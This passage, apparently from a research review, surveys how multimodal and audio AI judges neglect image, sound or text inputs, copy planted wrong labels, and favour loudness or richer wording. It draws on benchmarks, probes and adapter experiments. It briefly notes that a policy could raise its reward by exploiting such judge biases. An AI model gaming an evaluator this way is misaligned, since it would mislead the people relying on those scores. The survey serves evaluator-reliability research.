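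1. In blueprint judging, the judge gets a written description of a clip, with a transcript, details of the speaker and acoustic features such as "mean pitch is high". The description can also include a label from a specialist classifier. It normally replaces the audio, but Park and colleagues also supplied both together.
2. In reference-conditioned judging, the judge hears the clip and sees a reference label.
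3. In pairwise judging, the judge hears two clips and picks one.

For the wrong-label test, they put a deliberately wrong specialist label in the blueprint. The emotion task used 240 acted clips of eight emotions, spoken with neutral sentences so that the words gave nothing away. The language task used clips in English, French, German and Japanese. The table shows accuracy from the audio alone, then from the audio with a blueprint that contains the wrong label:

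| Judge | Emotion, audio alone | Emotion, wrong label added | Language, audio alone | Language, wrong label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

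When given the wrong emotion label, five judges scored 0.10 or below, worse than random guessing (0.125). The four judges that could identify the language almost perfectly from the audio rejected the wrong language label. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy the label when they can't check it against the audio.

Copying the emotion label is defensible, because the specialist classifier is right on 80% of these clips and Gemini-3-Flash on 47%. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the seven wrong emotions, the classifier is about 4.5 times as likely as Gemini-3-Flash to be right when the two disagree. Under the same assumptions, it is almost twice as likely to be right when it disagrees with Audio-Flamingo-3, the best listener. A judge that knew only these averages should side with the classifier in every disagreement, and would score zero on a test in which every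 label is wrong. It's unclear whether the judges have any estimate of the classifier's accuracy, or whether they hear more of the emotion than their answers show.

The language result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the blueprint includes a transcript, which shows what the language is. Without any audio, the four good listeners' accuracy with the wrong label was still 0.80–1.00 (GPT-4o replaced GPT-Audio, which doesn't accept text-only input).

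Reference-conditioned judging is a cleaner test, since the judge gets only the clip and the label. Park and colleagues measure the reference-follow rate, the share of wrong labels that the judge repeats:

$$\text{RF}=\Pr[\hat y=r \mid r\neq y]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the judge's answer, $r$ is the reference label and $y$ is the true label. A judge that repeats 60 of 240 wrong labels has a rate of 0.25. On language, Gemini-3-Flash never repeated a wrong label, and four of the other judges did so no more often than the paper's chance level of 0.33. On emotion, Gemini-3-Flash's rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. This difference fits the reliability explanation well.

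### Effects of the prompt and the order of clips

Several other results don't fit this argument. A label's position in the prompt is weak evidence of its accuracy, but GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it was a hint in the scoring rubric. Audio-Flamingo-3 identifies languages almost perfectly, yet it repeated 89% of wrong language labels placed in the rubric, compared with only 7% of those placed before the question.

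Voxtral-Small-24B is barely better than chance at recognizing emotion in audio, so it should rely heavily on a reference label. But it repeated at most 25% of the wrong labels, and it was right only 32% of the time even when the prompt contained the correct one. When the label came in a blueprint instead, the model almost always copied the specialist.

In pairwise judging, Park and colleagues played each pair in both orders and measured the position-lock rate, the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same slot both times. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's rate was 1.00 on all four tasks, which might be a harmless default if a judge can't hear any difference. Audio-Flamingo-3 also had a rate of 1.00 when one clip was clean and the other had noise as loud as the speech, even though it picked the angry clip over the neutral one 95% of the time.

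Gemini-3-Flash's lock rate on matching a speaker's voice also depended on the file format. It was 0.17 when the clips were joined into one recording and 1.00 when the same clips were separate files. Reliability weighting could explain this only if the judge processed audio much less accurately from separate files, but on the other three tasks, separate files barely changed its results or made them only somewhat worse.

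In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested whether models still follow text when they hear well. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 97.2% of questions about short spoken clips correctly from the recordings and 93.9% from machine transcripts. Billa then added a written transcript with one detail changed, such as "five cats" for "three cats", and told the model to answer from what it heard. The model followed the altered text 16.6% of the time. It did so only 1.6% of the time when a machine transcript replaced the recording.

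The comparison slightly favours the machine transcripts, because Billa kept only those that had the key detail right. But when given only the recordings, the model misjudged fewer than 3% of them, too few to explain the difference. It seems to use written evidence more readily than equally good spoken evidence.

Billa also found some support for reliability weighting. In English and Japanese, describing the altered transcript as deliberately corrupted cut the text-following rate from 19.0% to 3.8%, which fits the idea that a source should count for less after such a warning. Asking the model to transcribe the audio before answering should also have lowered the rate, but it raised it to 33%.

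### How much balance helps

If a model can be right to rely on its channels unequally, training methods that equalise them can overcorrect. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 rebalancing methods on seven datasets. Nearly all of them beat ordinary joint training, so a large part of the original imbalance was harmful.

They measure imbalance with Shapley values, which average the accuracy gained by adding a channel over every possible order of adding the channels. With two channels, the difference between the Shapley values is the model's accuracy with only the first channel minus its accuracy with only the second. A model that scores 55% from sound alone and 30% from video alone has an imbalance of 0.25.

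Xu and colleagues then varied the strength of two methods for reducing imbalance on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express six emotions. As imbalance fell, accuracy rose to a peak, which they call the relative balance point. Accuracy dropped when they reduced imbalance beyond that point, in some cases below that of ordinary joint training. They argue that the channels carry different amounts of information, so forcing them to contribute equally undervalues the more informative one.

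The two readings behave the same way. Raising the image's weight from 0 to 0.1 reduces the error, but at 0.2 the benefit is gone, and above 0.2 the estimator would do better without the image.

*Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) applies the inverse-variance rule to training. On AVE, a collection of clips of everyday events, a sound-only network was right 62.2% of the time and a video-only network 31.4%. Ordinary joint training reached 66.2%, and three gradient-balancing methods did slightly worse (63.6–65.6%). Weighting the channels by estimated variance reached 72.9%. Some of the gain came from an additional loss that trains each channel separately. On CREMA-D, that loss alone raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, and the full method reached 76.6%.

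All of these models are small classifiers, and none is an evaluator. Still, they are a warning against treating equal reliance as the goal.

### When the better channel loses

Reliability weighting predicts that a model will neglect its less informative channel. In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found the opposite on CREMA-D. A network trained on video alone was right 75.9% of the time, and one trained on sound alone 62.6%. The joint network reached only 61.1%, and the video part of its output was right 22.7% of the time.

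Their method, adaptive gradient modulation, raised the joint network's accuracy to 78.5%. It estimates each channel's contribution by blanking the others, so unlike OGM-GE it doesn't need separate branches. It also lets one channel stay ahead and slows it only when its lead exceeds the average lead so far.

To measure what joint training does to a channel, Li and colleagues compare the joint network with one trained on that channel alone. They fit a linear predictor that tries to recover the single-channel network's output $C(x_i)$ from the joint network's final features $z_i$. The competition strength is the share of the variation that the predictor $f$ misses:

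$$d=\frac{\sum_i\big(C(x_i)-f(z_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(C(x_i)-\bar C\big)^2}$$

A competition strength of 0 means that the joint features preserve everything the single-channel network computes, and 1 means that they preserve none of it. On CREMA-D, the strength was 0.76 for video and 0.46 for sound. Modulation changed these to 0.51 and 0.66, which shifted the network towards video, the better channel. On UR-Funny, a dataset for detecting humour, video was the least informative of three channels but had the lowest competition strength (0.11). Li and colleagues found no correlation between how informative a channel is and its competition strength.

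Which channel is more informative also depends on the set-up. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CREMA-D, sound alone did slightly better than video alone. But a joint network that scores 15 points lower than its video channel could score alone is weighting the channels poorly.

### When the text cue stops working

Weights that are ideal in training can be badly wrong on new data. Suppose the text reading's standard deviation rises from 1 to 6 because the wording no longer predicts the right answer, while the image's stays at 3:

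| Weight on text | Weight on image | Error on familiar data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 3.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.41 | 2.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The weights that work best on the familiar data give the worst result on the new data, where their error is about twice that of the best weights (0.2 and 0.8). The POVID reward model's collapse on RLHF-V fits this pattern.

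An ideal estimator would detect the change and adjust. This is feasible when the damage is visible, as with the scrambled passages and blurred images in Barua and colleagues' experiment. But a phrase that predicted the label in training and no longer does still looks the same, so nothing in the input indicates that the evaluator should give it less weight.

Equal weights would reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar data but protect against this failure. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how different the new data will be. In reinforcement learning, the new data may be very different, since the policy's answers change in response to the evaluator's scores.

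### Reporting what it cannot read

An evaluator that reads images poorly can be right to give them little weight, but it shouldn't be confident about a question that only the image could settle. If the text carries no information about the colour of a laptop, the estimate depends on the image alone and its standard deviation is 3, not 0.95. An evaluator comparing two answers about the colour should likewise give a probability close to 0.5. A reward model that scores one answer 5 points higher for its wording implies a 99.3% probability that this answer is better.

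The audio judges were rarely this cautious. In the reference test, all six, including the two that identify emotion from audio little better than chance, gave a usable emotion label for essentially every clip. The task called for a label, though, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

Models have a signal of uncertainty that they could report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, asked models to name the colour of a shape and made the images harder by shrinking the shape, covering part of it or adding other shapes. They measured the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is near zero when one word has nearly all the probability and higher when the probability is spread over several words. For one 7-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from about 0.25 on the easiest images to over 1.5 on the hardest.

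A developer could ask an evaluator the underlying question with only the image, then shrink the score difference between the two answers being compared when the entropy of the evaluator's responses is high. The policy would then learn less from pairs that the evaluator can't check. This would be harder for long answers, which make many claims and so need many questions. It also wouldn't catch a confident misreading, because the entropy would be low.

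## How common the neglect is in current judges, and which channel loses

The amount of neglect researchers find depends on which judge they test and which input they remove. The broadest comparison so far is MM-JudgeBias, the benchmark that includes the black-image test. Lee and colleagues built its 1,804 items mostly around pictures from 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions about each picture. Human reviewers chose the best one and rejected it if a person could answer it without seeing the picture. Three models of varying strength then wrote the answers for the judges to grade.

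### Nine changes to a judge's input

Each judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes to the input. Five changes should lower the score because they remove or contradict something the judge needs. They substitute a black image, an empty question, both at once, an unrelated image, or an unrelated question. The other four should not affect the score. They add a caption to the question, add an irrelevant image to a text-only task, alter the image's appearance, or print keywords from the question on the image.

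For the first five changes, Lee and colleagues measure Bias-Deviation:

$$\text{BD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right]$$

Here $y$ is the original mark and $\hat y$ the mark after the change, so a fall from 9 to 7 gives 0.25. A judge whose marks never fall scores 0, and one whose marks always fall to 1 scores 1. The formula ignores rises, so random variation alone produces a positive score. If every 9 were equally likely to become an 8 or a 10, Bias-Deviation would be 0.06. GPT-4.1 mini's score on black images was 0.049, so it may not have responded to the missing picture.

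| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.278 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.589 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.354 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.211 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.121 | 0.989 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.976 |

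The average covers 30 configurations, because Lee and colleagues ran four of the 26 models both with and without extended reasoning. In 16 of the 30, an unrelated image lowered marks by less than half the possible amount. Neglect of the image was therefore common among these judges but far from universal. Neither training a model to criticise answers nor making it larger prevented the neglect. LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse on unrelated images than the 7-billion-parameter version (0.250 against 0.452).

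Judges can also neglect the text. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores sharply when the picture was missing, but much less when the question was missing. On average, the judges responded about as weakly to a missing question as to a missing picture.

The two channels differ much more when the content is wrong instead of missing. Marks fell by 0.976 for an unrelated question and by 0.516 for an unrelated image. Part of this gap must come from the image test being harder. In one item, the answer is about crabs in a food web and the substituted question is about the number of victims in a legal case. A judge can detect that mismatch from the text alone, but it has to use the picture to detect an unrelated image.

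### When the mark should not fall

A judge can sometimes evaluate an answer properly even when an input is missing. One answer in the benchmark states that the tag on the shirt with white text on a black background shows size M. A judge can easily infer the question from this and check the answer against the photograph, so it is reasonable to give the same mark as when the question is present. Gemini 3 Pro's low score for missing questions may partly reflect such items. It scored 0.988 when the question and the picture were both missing.

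Some black-image items have the same problem despite the human review. One question is whether the facade of a large logistics building is more likely to be brick or metal. The answer given is metal, and the main reason offered is that such buildings usually have metal cladding. A judge could find that reasoning convincing without seeing the picture.

Even when the picture is essential, the lowest mark isn't obviously the right one for a judge that can't see it. Suppose that 60% of answers are correct and deserve a 9, and the rest deserve a 2. A judge with no picture and no other clue might give every answer the average, 6.2. Scores for correct answers then fall by 2.8 points out of 8, or 0.35, while scores for wrong answers rise, which counts as zero. The average over all answers is a Bias-Deviation of 0.21, slightly above GPT-5.1's score on black images, so GPT-5.1's score could reflect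 a sensible response to missing evidence.

The unrelated-image test is less open to this objection, because the judge receives a picture that doesn't fit the answer. GPT-5.1's 0.296 on that test is therefore better evidence of neglect than its 0.192 on black images. A judge might still treat the picture as a wrong attachment, but then it shouldn't give a high mark.

Lee and colleagues let three judges reply "N/A" when they couldn't assess an answer. GPT-5 mini did so on 52.0% of items with no question but only 8.8% of items with a black image. Its marks on the remaining black-image items fell about as little as before. The prompt offered "N/A" for an unclear instruction or response and didn't mention images, which may explain some of the difference. But a judge that checked the image would presumably have been unable to assess most of the black-image items.

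### Extended reasoning and stricter prompts

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, mostly helped judges respond to missing pictures. Claude Opus 4.5's score on black images rose from 0.539 to 0.680, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.113 to 0.391. Scores on unrelated images changed little, with Opus falling from 0.973 to 0.959 and Flash-Lite rising from 0.585 to 0.634. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary version on both tests. GPT-5.1 and o3 ran with high reasoning effort and still scored poorly, so a judge can evidently reason at length and still ignore the picture.

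Telling the judge what to reason about had a larger effect in some cases. Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the judge break down the rubric and inspect each input separately before giving a mark. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 0.111 to 0.372 on black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 on unrelated images, but fell from 0.995 to 0.852 on unrelated questions. The improvement on images is consistent with judges being able to read more of an image than they use under ordinary prompts.

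### Newer judges

Newer models have replaced all the judges in the table. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so nobody outside the companies can say how often the strongest current models neglect an input when judging. The newest judges with published results appear to be Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, audited Gemini-3.5-Flash in August 2026, along with eight older judges. They used a demanding version of the swap test. Each item has a chain of reasoning with one false claim about a picture. They edited the picture to make the claim true, which should reverse the judge's verdict. Their Verdict Grounding Score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when they only re-encode the original picture. Averaged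 over four small datasets, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20 and Llama-3.2-Vision about zero.

They argue that such scores exaggerate neglect, since an edit can't change the verdict if the judge fails to read the edited detail. To allow for this, they also measure how often a judge prefers correct reasoning to the version with the false claim, using the original picture. A judge that couldn't see the picture would succeed at most half the time. Under their assumptions,

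$$\text{missed edits}=\text{detection rate}-\text{grounding score}-\text{re-encoding changes}$$

Gemini-3.5-Flash reads the original detail but not the edited one in about 14% of cases (0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14).

Their clearest false alarm is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It detected the false claim every time but had a grounding score of zero. The calculation assumes that the false claim can't be detected from the text alone, which is doubtful for ScienceQA. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) found that models given the right question and the wrong picture beat random guessing on ScienceQA by 17.5 points. Llama may have detected the false claim from general knowledge, in which case the low score was correct. The "missed edits" also include cases in which the judge perceives the change but its expectations outweigh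 it, which is a form of neglect.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by adding text instead of removing an input. They kept the picture, question and short answer fixed and attached a plausible explanation of the answer. The wrong answers were mistakes made by GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with one.

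However, they also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong using a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d'=z(\text{rejection rate, wrong answers})-z(\text{rejection rate, correct answers})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and $d'=0$ means that the judge can't tell correct from incorrect at all. The average rates above give a $d'$ of about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them. The explanations made the judges more lenient but didn't clearly make them worse at using the picture, which they already did poorly.

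Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when these came with plain explanations (67.7%, up from 61.5% without them, for Gemini, and 38.5%, up from 28.1%, for Luna). Luna still accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers with plain explanations, and explanations made it more lenient on a separate dataset. Newer judges probably do better on average, but GPT-5.1 came out after o3 and scored lower on both image tests in MM-JudgeBias.

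### Conflicts between text, images and sound

Models that take in text, images and sound together usually don't follow the text when the three conflict. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten such models 1,000 inputs in which each channel pointed to a different answer. The text might describe a bird while the picture showed a vehicle and the recording was of a musical instrument. The model then chose which of three options best described the input's main subject.

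Eight of the ten models followed the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each followed the text 52% of the time. Every model followed the sound less than 21% of the time.

When only the text and the image disagreed, all ten models favoured the image, including the two that favoured text in the three-way conflicts. A preference between two channels can therefore reverse when a third is present, which makes it hard to rank the channels even for a single model.

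Besides using a different channel, a photograph shows what a sentence only asserts. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by sometimes replacing the photograph with a picture of a written sentence, and the recording with a synthetic voice speaking one. It presented 2,000 three-way conflicts in all four combinations of image and audio versions, for 8,000 samples, and asked five models open-ended questions about them.

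In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and evidence type, the model followed the image more often than any other channel. Most models followed photographs more often than pictures of sentences. With synthetic speech as the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time when it was a photograph and 12.7% when it was a written sentence. For audio, models generally followed spoken sentences more often than real recordings. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 E4B followed real recordings in 0.9% of cases and spoken sentences in 25.4%. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train vision encoders to recognise what a picture shows, but train many audio encoders to transcribe speech.

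Input order also mattered. When the images showed written sentences and the audio contained spoken ones, Gemma followed the image 75.9% of the time when it came first, 17.4% when it came in the middle and 46.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5-Omni tended to favour whichever channel came just before the question. No channel was more reliable than the others in these conflicts, so the best response was to report the disagreement. Four of the five models did this in less than 14% of cases under every condition.

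None of these models was acting as a judge, and they saw only one sentence of text, far less than a judge reads. The results may still partly carry over to judges. Gemini 3 Pro responded strongly to missing pictures and weakly to missing questions, which would fit the preference for images that Yan and colleagues found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the models and tasks differ.

### Guessing from the picture alone

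Efforts to stop models from guessing without the picture have made it easier for them to guess without the question. Madaan and colleagues tested three open models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and took the models' majority answer. To isolate the picture's contribution, they replaced each question with one from another item but kept the original answer options. On MMBench, a widely used test of visual abilities, the models still beat random guessing by 41 points.

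A model can score well without reading the question when the picture clearly illustrates one of the options. In one example, the picture shows two creatures, the options are four kinds of biological relationship, and the original question has been replaced with one asking where a giraffe is. The models still chose "symbiotic", the correct answer to the original question.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs. One of them, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, balanced so that neither input alone predicts the answer. The models scored 90% with both inputs, 56% with only the right question and 50% with only the right picture. On the other benchmarks, larger models relied on a single input at least as much as smaller ones did, and sometimes more.

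A benchmark for judges needs the same balance. If every wrong answer contradicts the picture, a judge can score well by comparing each answer with the picture, without checking whether it addresses the question.

### What speech judges respond to

Sound usually lost in the three-way conflicts, but speech judges do respond to it. In *StanceBench*, Wang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) asked judges to assess how speakers came across in improvised conversations between people told to be, for example, warm or aloof. They compared one judge's verdicts from the audio with its verdicts from a transcript. For this judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they measured how often it ranked a speaker with the positive role above one with the negative role, where 0.5 is chance.

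Without the audio, the judge's accuracy on the assigned roles fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for honesty and from 0.74 to 0.69 for warmth. Conflict regulation, meaning whether the speaker stays calm, was the only one of nine traits to improve (0.62 to 0.67). The judge could therefore reach most of its accuracy from the transcript alone. But for warmth, its correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.81 to 0.24. These correlations are rough, because the human ratings covered only 122 cases across all nine traits, but they suggest that accuracy on the assigned roles understates how much the audio contributed.

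A judge can also use a channel and pick up the wrong things from it. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, audited six evaluators of speech quality, five of which compare pairs of clips. They changed one property at a time and had people compare some of the same clips. A preference of 0.5 means no preference:

| Comparison | Judges' average preference | People's preference |
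|---|---|---|
| Clip made 6 decibels louder, over the original | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording, over concise wording with the same meaning | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Sad delivery, over neutral | 0.403 | 0.217 |
| Happy delivery, over neutral | 0.531 | 0.407 |

All five pairwise judges favoured the louder of two clips whose speech was otherwise identical. People did too, so the judges don't give loudness more weight than listeners do. But loudness is poor evidence of speech quality, and a policy trained on such a judge could improve its score by getting louder. The judges valued happy delivery more than people did, but penalised sad delivery less.

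The judges preferred richer wording more strongly than humans did, and this gap was the largest among the properties they favoured. Padding the concise clip with silence or repeating it didn't make it win, so the judges weren't just rewarding length. Their preference for richer wording resembles the preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found in judges of text about images. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the property that had changed and mostly used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody", so they were little help in finding the cause.

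Almost every model in these studies uses its input channels unevenly, but the favoured channel varies with the model, the task, the form of the evidence and even the order of the inputs. Most of the models in the conflict tests followed the image, which is hard to explain by the head start that pretraining gives to text alone.

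## Whether the ignored information is missing or present but unused

The choice between a better encoder and different training or prompting depends on whether the ignored information reaches the layers that produce the answer. Much of the best evidence comes from speech models that answer questions, because researchers can separate a recording's words from everything else in it.

### What a linear probe measures

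A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that researchers can fit to a model's activations. They keep the model frozen, run it on labelled examples and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{label}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

fits the labels, and measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. This accuracy is called the readout. A probe at every layer shows where the information is easy to read.

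A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose one coordinate of $h$ averages +0.1 for high-pitched clips and −0.1 for low-pitched ones, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. A probe that checks the sign is right 98% of the time. But if the later layers give that coordinate zero weight, the pitch has no effect on the model's answer.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaces the activations for one image with those for another and measures how often the model's answer moves towards its answer for the second image.

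### What a recording adds to its words

*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks, most of which it sorted into three classes. Lexical tasks need only the words. Attribute tasks concern a property of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, and structure tasks concern patterns within the recording, such as which word is stressed.

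Silencing a recording would remove its words too, so they used two comparisons that keep the words:

$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

$O$ is accuracy with the original recording, and $T$ is accuracy when a synthetic voice reads the transcript. $A$ is accuracy with the written transcript, and $AO$ is accuracy with both transcript and recording. $T$ averages a female and a male reading, so a model gains no advantage by judging the speaker's gender from the synthetic voice. $S$ also reflects differences between natural and synthetic speech, and $H$ depends on how well the model combines text with sound. A pattern that appears in both $S$ and $H$ is therefore more trustworthy than a pattern that appears in only one.

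On lexical tasks, the recording added about 1 point at most for both Gemini and the average open model. On structure tasks, Gemini was right 75.4% of the time and the open models 33.5%. The recording added 26.4 points ($S$) and 22.6 points ($H$) for Gemini, but only 3.1 and 2.7 for the open models.

Peng and colleagues probed two of the open models to find out whether they lacked the information. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a separate audio encoder, while Gemma-4 12B feeds pieces of the sound wave almost directly into the language model. For the pitch test, they joined two utterances by the same speaker and shifted their pitch in opposite directions. The probe's accuracy reached 97.9% at layer 4 of Gemma and 88.0% at layer 2 of Qwen. When asked which part was higher, Gemma was right 49.4% of the time and Qwen 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

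Many of these cues then fade. In Gemma, the readouts for gender, accent, emotion, background scene, pitch and word stress all decline between layers 10 and 25 of 48. In Qwen, several decline between layers 2 and 11 of 28. But a probe at the last layer was still 96.2% accurate at identifying which word a speaker had prolonged, while the model's answers were right only 37.1% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

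So information can reach the language model and fade before the answer, or it can last to the end and go unused. The gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's exaggerates both problems, though, because the probes are trained on labelled examples and, on structure tasks, are also given the segment boundaries, which the model has to find itself. The probes also read only the audio positions, so a drop in their accuracy could mean that the model has moved the information elsewhere. The model's near-chance answers about pitch suggest that it hasn't moved the information in a form it can use.

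### Retraining the layers where cues fade

Peng and colleagues then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, in the layers where the readout falls. The training data contained 103,878 questions about sound. The training also penalised any departure from the original model's answers on another 16,000 items, to protect the models' understanding of words.

| Model | Attribute accuracy | Structure accuracy | $S$ on structure tasks | $H$ on structure tasks |
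|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, before | 34.7 | 35.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4 12B, after | 53.6 | 66.2 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before | 56.7 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after | 69.5 | 78.4 | 38.9 | 46.0 |

Average lexical accuracy stayed within 1 point of the original. Across 11 probed tasks, answers improved by about 27 points in both models, but the last-layer readout rose by only 6.7 points in Gemma and 11.0 in Qwen. Much of the gain probably comes from better use of information that was already present, though the probes can't measure exactly how much.

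The adapters might instead have taught the models how to handle the question formats. To check, Peng and colleagues switched the adapters on only at the audio positions or only at the text positions. In Gemma, the audio positions recovered 76% of the gain on attribute tasks and 57% on structure tasks, compared with 22% and 33% for the text positions. In Qwen, the audio positions recovered 68% on attribute tasks, but on structure tasks the audio and text positions each recovered only about a third. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from processing the sound differently, except on Qwen's structure tasks.

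The gain in structure accuracy also depended on which layers had adapters. Adapters in Gemma's layers 10–25 raised it by 30.8 points, compared with 11.4 for the last 16 layers. Training all 48 layers raised it by 34.9 points but lowered lexical accuracy by 2.5.

The training questions shared formats with 34 of the test tasks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other questions. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks with no matching format, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points for Gemma and rose by 4.3 for Qwen.

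*TAC2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model based on Qwen3-Omni. Adapters raised the early readout of relative loudness only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81, but raised the late readout from 0.87 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Cues that weaken inside the encoder

Other cues weaken before they reach the language model. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 questions about clips whose words contradict the voice, such as an elderly-sounding speaker claiming to be a child. Across 12 models, answers matched the voice 15.3% of the time and the words 64.3%. Playing the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible, raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 17.4% to 38.8%, so the model must have been able to detect more in the audio than its original answers showed.

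Probes in Audio Flamingo 3 showed two different problems. The speaker's identity became easier to read in the deeper layers of the language model, but the model's answers stayed poor. Pitch, volume, speed and vocal range were often easiest to read in the early or middle layers of the encoder. They became harder to read towards its end, and often harder still at the projection, the step that converts the encoder's output into the language model's format. Pang and colleagues attribute the loss in the encoder to its training on transcription, which rewards keeping the words.

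The gender probe needs a separate check because the words in every clip state the wrong gender, so a probe could score perfectly by predicting the opposite of the stated gender. Pang and colleagues found the same general pattern on VoxCeleb2, a collection of ordinary speech.

Their repair gives stronger evidence than the probes. A small network reads the question and chooses how to mix several encoder layers, including middle ones, before the sound enters the language model. Here is Qwen2-Audio after fine-tuning with and without the mixer:

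| Task | Fine-tuned, last encoder layer only | Fine-tuned with the mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 36.5 | 99.5 |
| Volume | 34.5 | 97.5 |
| Vocal range | 45.0 | 99.5 |
| Speaker identity | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| Number of speakers | 10.0 | 11.5 |

Access to the middle layers nearly solved the three comparison tasks but barely helped with the two speaker tasks. We would expect this if the encoder loses the comparison cues and the language model fails to use the speaker cues. The pattern is less clear in Audio Flamingo 3, where the mixer also improved speaker identity (from 9.0% to 33.5%) and speaker counting (from 20.0% to 42.5%).

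### Editing the internal signal

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for the same division in how four audio models handle intonation and emotion. They compared each model's accuracy when given the recording, the transcript alone, and the transcript with the cue written out. If a model scores 40% with the transcript alone, 50% with the recording, and 80% with the written cue, the recording provides a quarter of the improvement that the written cue does.

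In seven of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the model represented the cue but underused it. DeSTA2.5-Audio called every clip a statement, although a probe could separate questions from statements perfectly. Phi-4-multimodal, by contrast, represented emotion poorly. On the VESUS dataset, probes of its encoder never exceeded 52%, less than an untrained encoder achieved, while probes of the other three models reached about 72%.

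They also subtracted the average activation for neutral speech from the average for angry speech and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for every clip. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's detection of angry clips rose from 37% to 100%, but large edits also made it label some neutral clips as angry. The edits show that the internal signal can control the model's answer, but adding the same "angry" signal to every clip pushes the model toward that answer without recovering what it had detected in the audio.

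Amplifying the model's own audio signal would be a fairer test. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tried direct amplification and back-patching, which copies activations from later layers into earlier ones. Neither restored answers based on the audio. Back-patching also failed on the task other researchers had designed it for, so its failure here is weak evidence about the cause.

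### When a preference becomes readable

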